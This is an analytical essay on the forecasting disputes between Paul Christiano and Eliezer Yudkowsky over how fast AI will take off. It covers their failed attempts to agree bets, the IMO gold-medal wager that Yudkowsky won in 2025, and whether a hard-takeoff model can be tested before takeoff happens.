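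Christiano and Yudkowsky then considered a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's income grew smoothly and Yudkowsky would win if it jumped. Neither said what would count as a jump, though they could have agreed on a threshold, such as a fivefold rise in one year. Yudkowsky also worried that competition would hold down prices, so that income might stay flat while the tool became much more useful. The bet also required a probability from each side, and Yudkowsky had described a wide range of outcomes without giving odds on any of them.

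Christiano made a clearer forecast about Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. He thought it was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make and could not keep doing so, and he expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no rival forecast. He said readers should be impressed if Christiano was right, as long as Christiano named the other companies in advance. Christiano suggested TSMC as the comparison, and Yudkowsky replied that comparing two share prices would be a noisy test and that China might invade Taiwan.

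Christiano admitted that he had lost on a similar investment the year before, when his chipmakers rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. He and Yudkowsky never set a date for the new forecast. Over the next four years it failed badly, as Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion and its shares rose far more than TSMC's. Readers can count this against Christiano, but not in favor of Yudkowsky, who had declined to predict anything.

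Christiano had also invested heavily in AI companies relative to his savings. He thought Yudkowsky should be surprised that they kept rising, since Yudkowsky presumably didn't expect them to be worth tens of trillions of dollars before the end. Yudkowsky answered that he believed Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI who largely shared his view, had bought AI shares too. A person can expect a sudden takeoff and still expect AI companies to make a lot of money first, so a bet on their share prices would not have separated the two camps.

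Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to exchanging useful numbers when they discussed the cost of building advanced AI. Christiano asked what Yudkowsky would think if Google spent $100 billion on training one model. Yudkowsky said that once a single project cost more than about $50 billion, an onlooker should start to suspect that Christiano's view fit the world a little better. If spending reached $10 trillion, he thought that outcome would have been perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own, which would earn Christiano's view 4.3 bits of credit. Christiano guessed about $10 trillion for the whole effort, including chip factories and data centres, though he had already seen Yudkowsky's figure.

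A likelihood ratio stated in advance is almost as good as a bet, and this was the only one they produced that day. But the result could only count in Christiano's favour, because if spending stayed low he could say that the big projects had not started yet. Yudkowsky and Christiano were also measuring different things, since Yudkowsky's lower threshold applied to a single project and Christiano's estimate to an entire industry. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Whether that passes Yudkowsky's threshold depends on whether data centres that also serve paying customers count as one project to build advanced AI.

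### Trends that might break upward

Cotra wanted them to bet on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Her main example was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. She expected Yudkowsky to bet that scores would rise faster than Christiano thought. Christiano said he would base his forecast on how scores improved as models grew and a guess at how much larger developers would make them. Before betting, Yudkowsky wanted to know that this forecast differed from his own default. He said that, given two years of data on a test, he would not necessarily expect the trend to break. Cotra asked whether he would bet on six benchmarks instead of one, but he did not accept.

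The trend on MATH broke in June 2022, when Google reported that its model Minerva had solved about 50% of the problems. Forecasters whom the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had enlisted in 2021 had expected a best score of about 13% by then. Christiano never gave a figure for MATH, so it is unknown whether he would have lost a bet on it. But Yudkowsky could in principle have bet against the forecasters' trend, and he would have won within a year.

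Yudkowsky couldn't tell which trends would break, and said that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go. He expected surprises because people sometimes find the first working method for a problem sooner than anyone thought they would. He therefore wanted to bet on a portfolio of trends, much as an investor buys *options*, which pay out if a price moves far enough. He thought Christiano should sell such options cheaply, since Christiano seemed to believe in an orderly world. Cotra objected that Christiano trusted market prices more than Yudkowsky did and had no reason to sell below them. Christiano said he would probably sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds anyway, and would bet on any reasonable count of how many trends broke upward.

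A portfolio would have avoided the need to name the next Go. Suppose they had listed ten trends, with Christiano giving each a 10% chance of breaking upward within three years and Yudkowsky giving each 20%. (These figures are invented.) If the trends are independent, the chance that at least three break is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k},$$

which is 7% for Christiano's $p=0.1$ and 32% for Yudkowsky's $p=0.2$. They could have traded a ticket on this outcome at any price between 7 and 32 cents on the dollar, and if three or more trends had broken, Yudkowsky would have gained at least two bits.

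However, ten trends don't provide much evidence on average. Even if Yudkowsky's 20% were exactly right, he could expect to gain only about 0.06 bits per trend, so he would need more than sixty independent trends to expect a lead of four bits. AI trends also aren't independent, since a sudden rise in spending, for example, could push many of them up together. Still, a portfolio was the format best suited to what Yudkowsky believed, but nobody drew up the list. He said he might not take such a bet himself, but that other people might notice from Christiano's prices how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was.

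Yudkowsky did offer one general forecast, that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as it had between chess and Go. Christiano was keen to bet on this and asked which task to use. Yudkowsky wanted one with something like chess's Elo ratings, which place programs and people on one scale. Programming lacked such a scale, and Codex did only part of a programmer's job. Christiano suggested timing how long AI took to go from work that a $50,000-a-year engineer could do to work that required a $500,000-a-year engineer. Yudkowsky thought this measure would favour his own side.

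But both of them expected the interval to shrink. Christiano said programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur to champion in both games, and he expected other tasks to take years. Yudkowsky feared that if someone collected the historical intervals, he and Christiano would both extend the shrinking trend and arrive at the same forecast. Christiano replied that they could just predict particular numbers, such as the time AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. That example became the subject of their bet.

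### The least impressive thing that can't happen yet

Yudkowsky said in turn that if Christiano believed world output would double in four years before AI became overwhelming, he should be able to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do before that doubling. If AI did it early enough, people would have some time to notice that Christiano was wrong.

Yudkowsky had asked other people much the same question in 2017. In an essay that October, he described a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in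 which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%. None reached 80% within the two years, but one reached 90% before the end of 2019.

Christiano similarly complained that Yudkowsky, like the panel, was sure about the distant future but hesitant about the next two years. Yudkowsky had a partial defence, because the panel's claim was about timing, while his main claim was about how takeoff would go. Cotra thought he had made a claim about timing too. She took his bet with Caplan to mean that he thought the world had a more than two-thirds chance of ending by 2030, which should have given him plenty to disagree with other forecasters about before then. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later added a note to the chat saying that this misread Yudkowsky's view.

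Christiano easily listed things that he thought would not happen before the four-year doubling, such as factories that could build more factories in under two years and AI researchers that could do machine-learning experiments from 2020 without human help. Yudkowsky didn't expect such factories before the end of the world, so their absence would not have counted against either man. But he said that if Tesla were getting ready to build a factory that could copy itself completely, including its mines, chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be Christiano's and not his. He regretted that this test could only prove Christiano right. He thought that people would see some things only in his own world, but that those things would come late.

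Christiano also made some more ordinary predictions about what would happen before growth took off. He expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing, and other machines to halve it again in warehouses. He expected software to do most of the work in finance and lending and to replace most shipping brokers. Yudkowsky asked how to count a world in which chip factories became more and more automated but their products did not get cheaper. Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if costs fell by only half as much as the savings in labour implied. Yudkowsky then couldn't produce an independent estimate, because he had already seen Christiano's. They began to hide their estimates from each other until both had written one down.

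The *Turing test* seemed more promising, but Christiano's version gave them nothing to bet on for the next few years. In it, a fairly smart person who knows what to look for tries to tell an AI from a human. Christiano did not expect AI to pass before the four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to pass before the end of the world. They then discussed an easier test, in which a person talks to the AI for an hour to judge whether it is as smart as a human, without trying to expose it. Yudkowsky thought something like GPT-6 might pass, though more by fooling people than by being smart. He predicted it would include at least one major design change since GPT-3. Christiano thought bigger models, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough to overcome GPT-3's poor grasp of what was going on.

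This disagreement concerned systems only a few years away, so Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to define a major change. Christiano named possible changes and Yudkowsky classified them. Several that Yudkowsky called major had brought only modest gains, and Christiano pointed out that by this standard researchers were already making more than one major change a year. Both men would therefore expect several before GPT-6. Yudkowsky said that many major changes do little, and that he would not have recognised the importance of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, from a description alone.

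He had another reason for leaving the definition vague. Earlier that day he had said he would rather not tell people which innovations he considered fundamental, because he didn't want anyone to make them. This secrecy ruled out a public resolution rule, though he could have given a referee a sealed description to open later. By then he was running out of energy, and Christiano suggested they stop for the day.

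### Other questions

They discussed the following questions more briefly, mostly in a sentence or two:

| Question | Who raised it | What each side expected | Why no bet followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will coding models double or quadruple programmers' productivity? | Cotra | Christiano expected a very significant speed-up; Yudkowsky gave no estimate | No measure or date |
| Will good hardware and software researchers earn $20 million a year? | Cotra | Christiano was willing to bet on wages; neither man gave a figure | Yudkowsky did not take it up |
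| Will someone train a model with ten trillion parameters? | Cotra | Neither man gave a probability | They moved on to other questions |
| Will spending on AI research reach trillions of dollars? | Christiano | He expected it; Yudkowsky thought his model mostly ruled it out | It might come too late to be useful |
| Will self-driving cars be common before takeoff? | Yudkowsky | Christiano thought it very likely; Yudkowsky thought approval might come too late | No date or definition of "common" |
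| Will graphs of performance against model size jump near the threshold? | Christiano | He expected smooth curves; Yudkowsky said the jump might appear only on less popular tasks | Smooth curves would fit both views |
| Can a model the size of GPT-3 translate Chinese as well as a native speaker? | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky thought so, with better training; Christiano would not be surprised | They broadly agreed, and Yudkowsky would not give a date |
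| Within five years, will larger models using known techniques be clearly on track to improve themselves? | Christiano | He said perhaps 10%, and much more with a serious effort; he took Yudkowsky to think it unlikely | It depended on both men's judgement of what "on track" means |

Some of these would have been poor bets even if the two sides had agreed on terms. Within weeks of the conversation, researchers at Alibaba reported training a model with ten trillion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. But it was a sparse model, which uses only a small part of its network at a time, and it was little evidence about takeoff. Cotra's question about wages would have made a better bet. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers well over $20 million a year, and predicting that would have been a striking success.

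### The dispute over past forecasts

Because they had so few new forecasts to compare, Yudkowsky and Christiano kept returning to old ones. They first argued about how large a jump DeepMind had made in Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating it, and first estimated that DeepMind's best program had been five or six years ahead of the trend. He then estimated the lead again from Elo ratings. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind put its strongest program about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of roughly five, so the program was about eleven years ahead of the trend.

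Christiano allowed for DeepMind's extra hardware and for self-play inflating ratings, which brought his estimate of the jump down to between seven and nine years. He later settled on ten, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". Yudkowsky had suspected that someone chose the units afterwards to make the jump look small, but Christiano's graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. These figures support Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, but they don't undermine Christiano's explanation that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind did.

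They had similar trouble with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* extended the trend in computing power to forecast humanlike machines. Yudkowsky remembered a forecast of human-level AI in about 2010 or 2012, which would have been a clear failure of trend extrapolation. Christiano remembered about 2030, which looked rather good. They found the passage, which predicted that hardware powerful enough to run a humanlike machine would be available in $10 million supercomputers before 2010 and in $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Cotra thought Moravec had meant readers to use the later date, because researchers would need cheap machines to experiment with.

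Some readers thought Yudkowsky was avoiding making predictions that others could score. One summed up Christiano's complaint as saying that Yudkowsky should either stop treating AlphaGo as a point in his favour or produce bets on similar future events. Christiano said that Yudkowsky waffled on almost any prediction about the years before the end. In the comments, he added that if they went through predictions in advance, Yudkowsky would find that gradualists forecast much better than he imagined.

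Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed to be good at short-term timing, and that even things that are sure to happen eventually are extremely hard to date. When he said that the world's final descent could start in 2022, he was only admitting ignorance, though it sounded like a bold forecast to people who were sure that was impossible. One commenter defended him by saying he was more uncertain about the near future than Christiano. Since Yudkowsky also expected fairly gradual progress until takeoff, the commenter thought that no run of successful gradualist forecasts would change his mind in time.

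Yudkowsky was too uncertain to make confident forecasts, but he could still have kept a record of his probabilities. A person who gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events and sees about thirty of them happen has shown good judgement without being confident about any of them. If Yudkowsky had a wider and more accurate range of expectations than Christiano, a long list of probabilities would have shown it.

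### Why so few bets resulted

There is only weak evidence for the least charitable explanation of Yudkowsky's refusals to bet, that he feared losing in public. He had bet on other subjects, including a bet he lost that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and he openly discussed his loss on AlphaGo. In these chats he volunteered several observations that would count against him. He did say that learning to beat expert forecasters might gain him prestige but was not the right use of his effort, and Christiano called that fair. He also said "I don't think I know numbers", and that the last important number he had even vaguely suspected he knew was about the value of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Someone who thinks he has no advantage should decline to bet whether or not he fears embarrassment, so Yudkowsky's refusals don't reveal his motive.

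Drafting terms certainly hindered the search. The conversation on 21 September ran for nearly eight hours and produced no finished resolution rule. When Yudkowsky asked what would make Christiano suspect that he was living in Yudkowsky's world, Christiano suggested AI that looks very smart but adds little economic value, then said that all his suggestions seemed really hard to define. Yudkowsky proposed an easier method, in which they would talk freely about the next three years and someone would review the chat afterwards. If either man gave the other's prediction a thumbs-up, it would count for neither of them. Cotra wanted a spreadsheet, but Yudkowsky thought it would be so much work that nobody would do it.

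It has also been hard to find events that either side considers likely. If both forecasters keep all their probabilities between 25% and 75%, no single result can produce a likelihood ratio above 3, or 1.6 bits, so they would need many bets to learn much. They can still bet as long as their probabilities differ.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that he and Christiano made the same short-term forecasts. That was true of Moore's law and probably of many other trends, and Christiano also thought they mostly agreed. But they usually assumed this without exchanging probabilities. When they eventually exchanged them on the Olympiad, they differed enough to bet. Two commenters needed only one offer to find out whether they had anything to bet on. One expected a sudden jump in how long scientists can make mice live, and the other offered to stake $100 against the first commenter's $300 that it wouldn't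 happen. Those terms break even at a 75% chance of a jump, which the first commenter thought was about right, so they had nothing to bet on.

The transcripts best support another explanation, that the two men cared about different quantities. Christiano's listed topics were revenues, wages, benchmark scores, industry sizes and the price of computing. When he suggested measuring AI progress by how fast the computing needed for a given task was falling, Yudkowsky said it would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Yudkowsky was interested in whether a system had the core of general intelligence, which nobody knew how to measure. He said he had a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but when he imagined a sceptic asking what exactly had gone faster, he admitted that he didn't know.

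## The wager on the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The score needed for a gold medal depends on how hard the problems are. In some years four complete solutions are enough, and in others a contestant needs five.

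Christiano and Yudkowsky began discussing the Olympiad in November 2021, in the comments under their published chats. Christiano first said that an AI was significantly more than five years from a gold medal. Yudkowsky thought theorem proving, the branch of AI that searches for mathematical proofs, might be missing just one idea, as Go had been before AlphaGo. He said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about it in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the probability of a gold medal in 2024 at about 1%, which he soon raised to 2%, and the probability of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

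A reader mentioned that Metaculus put the chance at about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He later explained that he had disbelieved the Metaculus figure and doubled it.

Christiano then read through the exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He thought gold was unlikely in four of the years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold. He doubled his probability of gold to 8%, which happened to match the Metaculus forecast, and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem on the exam.

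### The terms

In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved some competition problems, Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. They were betting for credit as forecasters, not money. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. To make the bet easier to score, Christiano said, after emailing Yudkowsky, that he would treat the higher figure as exactly 16%.

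Christiano's other statement gave a probability of under 4% that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" in any of those four contests. To prevent arguments over which problem that was, he defined it as problem 6, the last one on the second day, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things). He expected programs to solve most geometry and some algebra problems mechanically, whereas hard combinatorics problems tend to need an idea specific to the problem.

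Readers criticised the rule for opposite reasons. One pointed out that the organisers don't care whether a problem is hard for machines. With the right tool, a computer could prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line, so this reader thought a machine was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought gold was much easier. In 2015, a program built for mechanical problems might have scored 35 points with no chance of solving problem 6.

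Christiano found both objections plausible. He guessed a 10% chance that a three-variable inequality would be the "hardest problem" in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That route alone had a 5% chance, more than he had allowed for all routes together. He offered to lose credit if it happened, though he would consider it a technicality. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so the only bet they made was on a gold medal.

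### How much credit was at stake

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit},$$

and if none did, Christiano would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13\text{ bits}.$$

Christiano gave the same figures, rounding his own possible gain to an eighth of a bit. The payoffs are unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely.

The evidence to expect from such a bet is small whoever is right. If 16% is the correct probability, Yudkowsky's expected lead is

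$$0.16\times 1-0.84\times 0.13\approx 0.05\text{ bits},$$

and if 8% is correct, Christiano's is

$$0.92\times 0.13-0.08\times 1\approx 0.04\text{ bits}.$$

Odds of 10 to 1 require 3.3 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky would need about 67 independent bets like this one to expect that much evidence in his favor, and Christiano would need about 82. Christiano said that such updates are slow and that he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

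One reader translated the credit into play money. If each man starts with 1,000 units, Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. A gold medal would leave Christiano with 667 and Yudkowsky with 1,333, twice as much. Without one, Christiano would have 1,037, about 8% more than Yudkowsky's 963.

Christiano had written that someone who trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. Another reader thought this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05, or 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. The likelihood ratio of 2 is correct for the two stated probabilities, but he pointed out that these came from a few hours of thought on each side. People mainly want to know whose model of AI is better, and a quick guess about a mathematics contest is imperfect evidence of that.

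He also encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher figure and risk more. At 30%, one reader's own estimate, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits against Christiano's 8% if there was a gold medal and lost 0.4 bits if there wasn't. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would have gone higher. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

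### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would take it as evidence that social facts and engineering effort, more than slow, smooth scaling of models, will determine how takeoff goes. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general.

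The change from 30% to 50% implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if the world is heading for a hard takeoff as otherwise. Given his overall 8%, he put the chance of gold at about 13% in a hard-takeoff world and 6% otherwise. By the same figures, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%. A gold medal would therefore have been much stronger evidence against the gradualist view than four years without one would have been for it.

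In the same post he listed what the bet would not test. It would provide little evidence about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It would not test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one, or whether investors pour money into economically important areas before takeoff, because proving theorems earns little. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

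A test with so many exemptions seems too weak to move anyone's probability of a hard takeoff by twenty points. Christiano may have been reacting mainly to how surprised he would be. A result that he gave an 8% chance would suggest that his picture of AI was wrong somewhere, even if he couldn't say where. He added that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. He would not change it at all for a silver or bronze, because he gave that about a 20% chance.

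### Silver in 2024

The first serious attempt came in July 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the programs 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold of 29.

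The programs worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Some readers thought the time limit was unimportant, since the programs might have finished sooner with more computers. Others suspected that the translators had given away an answer, because the formal version of problem 6 contained the number that contestants had to find. Gowers explained that the program had found this number itself by generating several hundred guesses, eliminating most with counterexamples and working on a shortlist.

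A silver medal did not count toward the bet. The score of 28 was one point short of gold, but the bet followed the rules of a public "grand challenge" on the Olympiad, which allows no partial credit on a problem, so the next possible score was 35.

### The rules before the last contest

Only the 2025 contest remained. Shortly before it, Christiano posted detailed rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where traders then put the chance at about 45%. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and had to submit one proof per problem. It could choose that proof from many of its own drafts, but a company could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

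The wager's deadline had also been ambiguous for nearly four years. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might include a program finished in December. Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. He said that he would have put the probability at about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 exam until the end of the year, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on those terms, they "just weren't predicting the same event".

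Christiano dismissed another reading, in which an AI could attempt any past Olympiad paper at any time, as obviously not what they had in mind. He was too quick to do so, because Yudkowsky's original comment had suggested testing the AI on past problems it had not seen in training. If a program had failed in July and then passed such a test in November, the two men would have had good reasons to disagree about who had won.

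### Gold in 2025

They did not need to have that argument. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the announcement, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, reading the official problems and writing its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's comment that the result surprised even many of its own researchers.

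Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Google DeepMind model had earned the same score by solving the same five problems, also within the time limit. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded these answers, using the criteria they apply to students. They confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct but did not check the system or how Google had run it. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

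Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with students' scores. Tao noted that a team of students would do far better if its leader could rewrite the questions, have six people work on each problem together, submit only the best answer, or withdraw quietly after a bad day. Companies can also keep their failures quiet. This makes it harder to judge how good the models are, but it matters much less for the bet, because Christiano had agreed in advance that one success among many companies would be enough.

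Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. Yudkowsky had won the bet and one bit of credit.

### The "hardest problem"

Mowshowitz wrote that the outcome was not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and no AI did. The outcome of the gold-medal bet was clear enough, but the forecast about the hardest problem has to be scored separately. That forecast was correct in both years, although in 2024 this was partly because of how the rule was worded.

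| Contest | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | "Hardest" under the rule | Did an AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

Google DeepMind described problem 6 of 2024 as the hardest in the competition, since only five contestants solved it, and AlphaProof solved it too. Under Christiano's rule it did not count, because it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof solved neither of that year's combinatorics problems. The exception that he had written into the rule two years earlier picked out what the program could not do. (AlphaProof's solution would probably have failed on time anyway.)

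The rule made no difference in 2025, because Problem 6 was combinatorics and OpenAI's model produced no solution to it. The forecast covered contests only up to 2025, so the 2026 results can't change its score. Christiano gained nothing over Yudkowsky for being right, because Yudkowsky had given no probability to compare with his. If Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have gained about 0.13 bits when every AI failed on these problems.

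### An easy paper

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the gold medals showed little new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which rise in steps of five, up to 50 for a "brutal" problem. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 five problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five problems that the new models solved were therefore no harder than problems that models had solved before the contest.

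Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, since a program with four chances needed only one favourable paper. But an easy paper also raises human scores, and with them the threshold for gold. The threshold rose from 29 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, so the 2025 models needed five complete solutions. Epoch AI does credit them with greater reliability, because they had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in any of the five. On a paper with two very hard problems, they might have solved only four, and that year's threshold would have determined whether four was enough for gold.

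### Other people's forecasts

Other forecasters shared Christiano's pessimism. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, superforecasters gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts on particular risks gave it 8.6%. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all.

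| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Mid-2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Metaculus | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Experts in the tournament | Mid-2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 2.6 bits |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Metaculus, whose question required the AI to be open source. The tournament's forecasters had less time left before the deadline but also more recent news to go on. Even so, Yudkowsky scored 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters, far more than his margin over Christiano, who scored 1.8 bits better than them. A good general forecasting record evidently did little to prevent forecasters from underestimating AI.

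The market that a reader of Christiano's post set up in 2022 did better than any of them. Early on, one trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%, and even 40% implies only 1.3 bits of surprise. But the market used play money, and the same trader complained that the bet would lock up funds for years, so an early price may not reflect what many people believed.

### Whose view of takeoff gained?

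The result gives Yudkowsky's supporters a good case. He picked a field where no trend pointed to a breakthrough, said that it might be one idea short of one, and described a scenario in which a shocking headline was followed a year later by a gold medal. That is roughly what happened, a year later than the dates he gave. He had also doubted that anyone can reliably rule out an AI achievement more than about two years ahead. Christiano replied that four years was a relatively short horizon for theorem proving, and he turned out to be wrong. Christiano himself had said that this outcome should raise the probability of a hard takeoff.

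But Yudkowsky got the 16% by doubling a public forecast that looked too low, not by applying a theory of self-improving minds. Anyone who thought AI was moving faster than Metaculus forecasters expected could have done the same. If the reader who described opinion in deep learning was right, many researchers who did not believe in a sudden takeoff would have given a higher number and earned more credit. The most likely explanation for the win is that Yudkowsky had wider error bars about timing, which are a virtue in a forecaster, but a gradualist can have them too.

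Christiano explained his error in similar terms. In his comment before the last contest, he said that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had competed in the Olympiad himself), and that Yudkowsky had naturally chosen the question on which they differed most. But he also said that bias was not the main reason for his low number, because public AI progress in mathematics had been faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

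The gold medal result fits gradual takeoff fairly well. The best score rose from four problems to five in a year. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff would require one project to get far ahead of the others, and none did. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems, and Epoch AI notes that a smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five with formal proofs. Christiano had also said in advance that the bet would not test smooth progress, which makes this objection more credible than if he had first raised it afterwards.

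AlphaProof, however, was a specialised system, while the 2025 models were language models that worked in ordinary prose. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose training methods. A mathematics contest can't test whether the skill carries over to other kinds of reasoning. If it does, the change of method was a bigger jump than it appears from the scores alone, and somewhat closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

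In November 2021, Christiano suggested a side bet on how far past the threshold the first gold-medal AI would score, a question that bore more directly on takeoff. He gave it only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected AI to jump past human level, might say 50% or more. Yudkowsky never gave a figure, and the bet was not made. Both of the language models that won gold solved five problems. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, that result would have gained Christiano about 0.7 bits, most of what he lost on the medal itself.

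## Whether a qualitative takeoff model can be tested before takeoff

One side won the Olympiad bet, but the result provided little evidence about takeoff. A sceptic could argue that the same will be true of every bet of this kind. An observation can test two models against each other only if they assign it different probabilities. The hard-takeoff model predicts ordinary progress until AI reaches a threshold, so observations before then cannot test it, and people may not be alive to assess the evidence afterwards.

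The statement about probabilities is correct by the definition of a likelihood ratio, but "ordinary progress" covers many possible histories. In one, AI makes AI research twice as fast for several years before anything dramatic happens. In another, AI is a useful assistant that hardly changes the pace of research until the last few months. Yudkowsky's model allows both, but gradualists think the years of faster research are much more likely. Unless his model makes those years just as likely, seeing them happen should somewhat reduce confidence in it. He accepted this in 2008, when he said that smooth progress up to average human ability would count somewhat against him.

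### A model that fits everything

A defender might answer that a hard takeoff is compatible with any history. If that means the hard-takeoff model gives each history the same probability as the gradualist model does, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no history can favour either model. But it may mean that the model spreads its probability evenly because it doesn't predict what will come before takeoff. In that case, evidence can still count against it. Suppose there are ten possible histories and the hard-takeoff model gives each 10%, while the gradualist model gives one of them 50% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If the 50% history happens, the evidence favours the gradualist model by 2.3 bits. If any other history happens, it favours the hard-takeoff model by about 0.8 bits.

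A model that truly fits everything equally well can't earn credit either. Imagine a supporter of Yudkowsky who is 60% confident of a hard takeoff and sees a 30% chance of another surprise like AlphaGo within five years. If that surprise would raise his confidence to 70%, five years without one must lower it to about 56%, because his possible later opinions have to average out to his present one:

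$$0.30\times0.70+0.70\times0.557\approx0.60.$$

Yudkowsky explained in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that if an observation would count as evidence for a hypothesis, its absence must count as evidence against it. By this rule, he can't claim AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for his takeoff model while also saying that events before the threshold don't test it.

### Whether the threshold gives any warning

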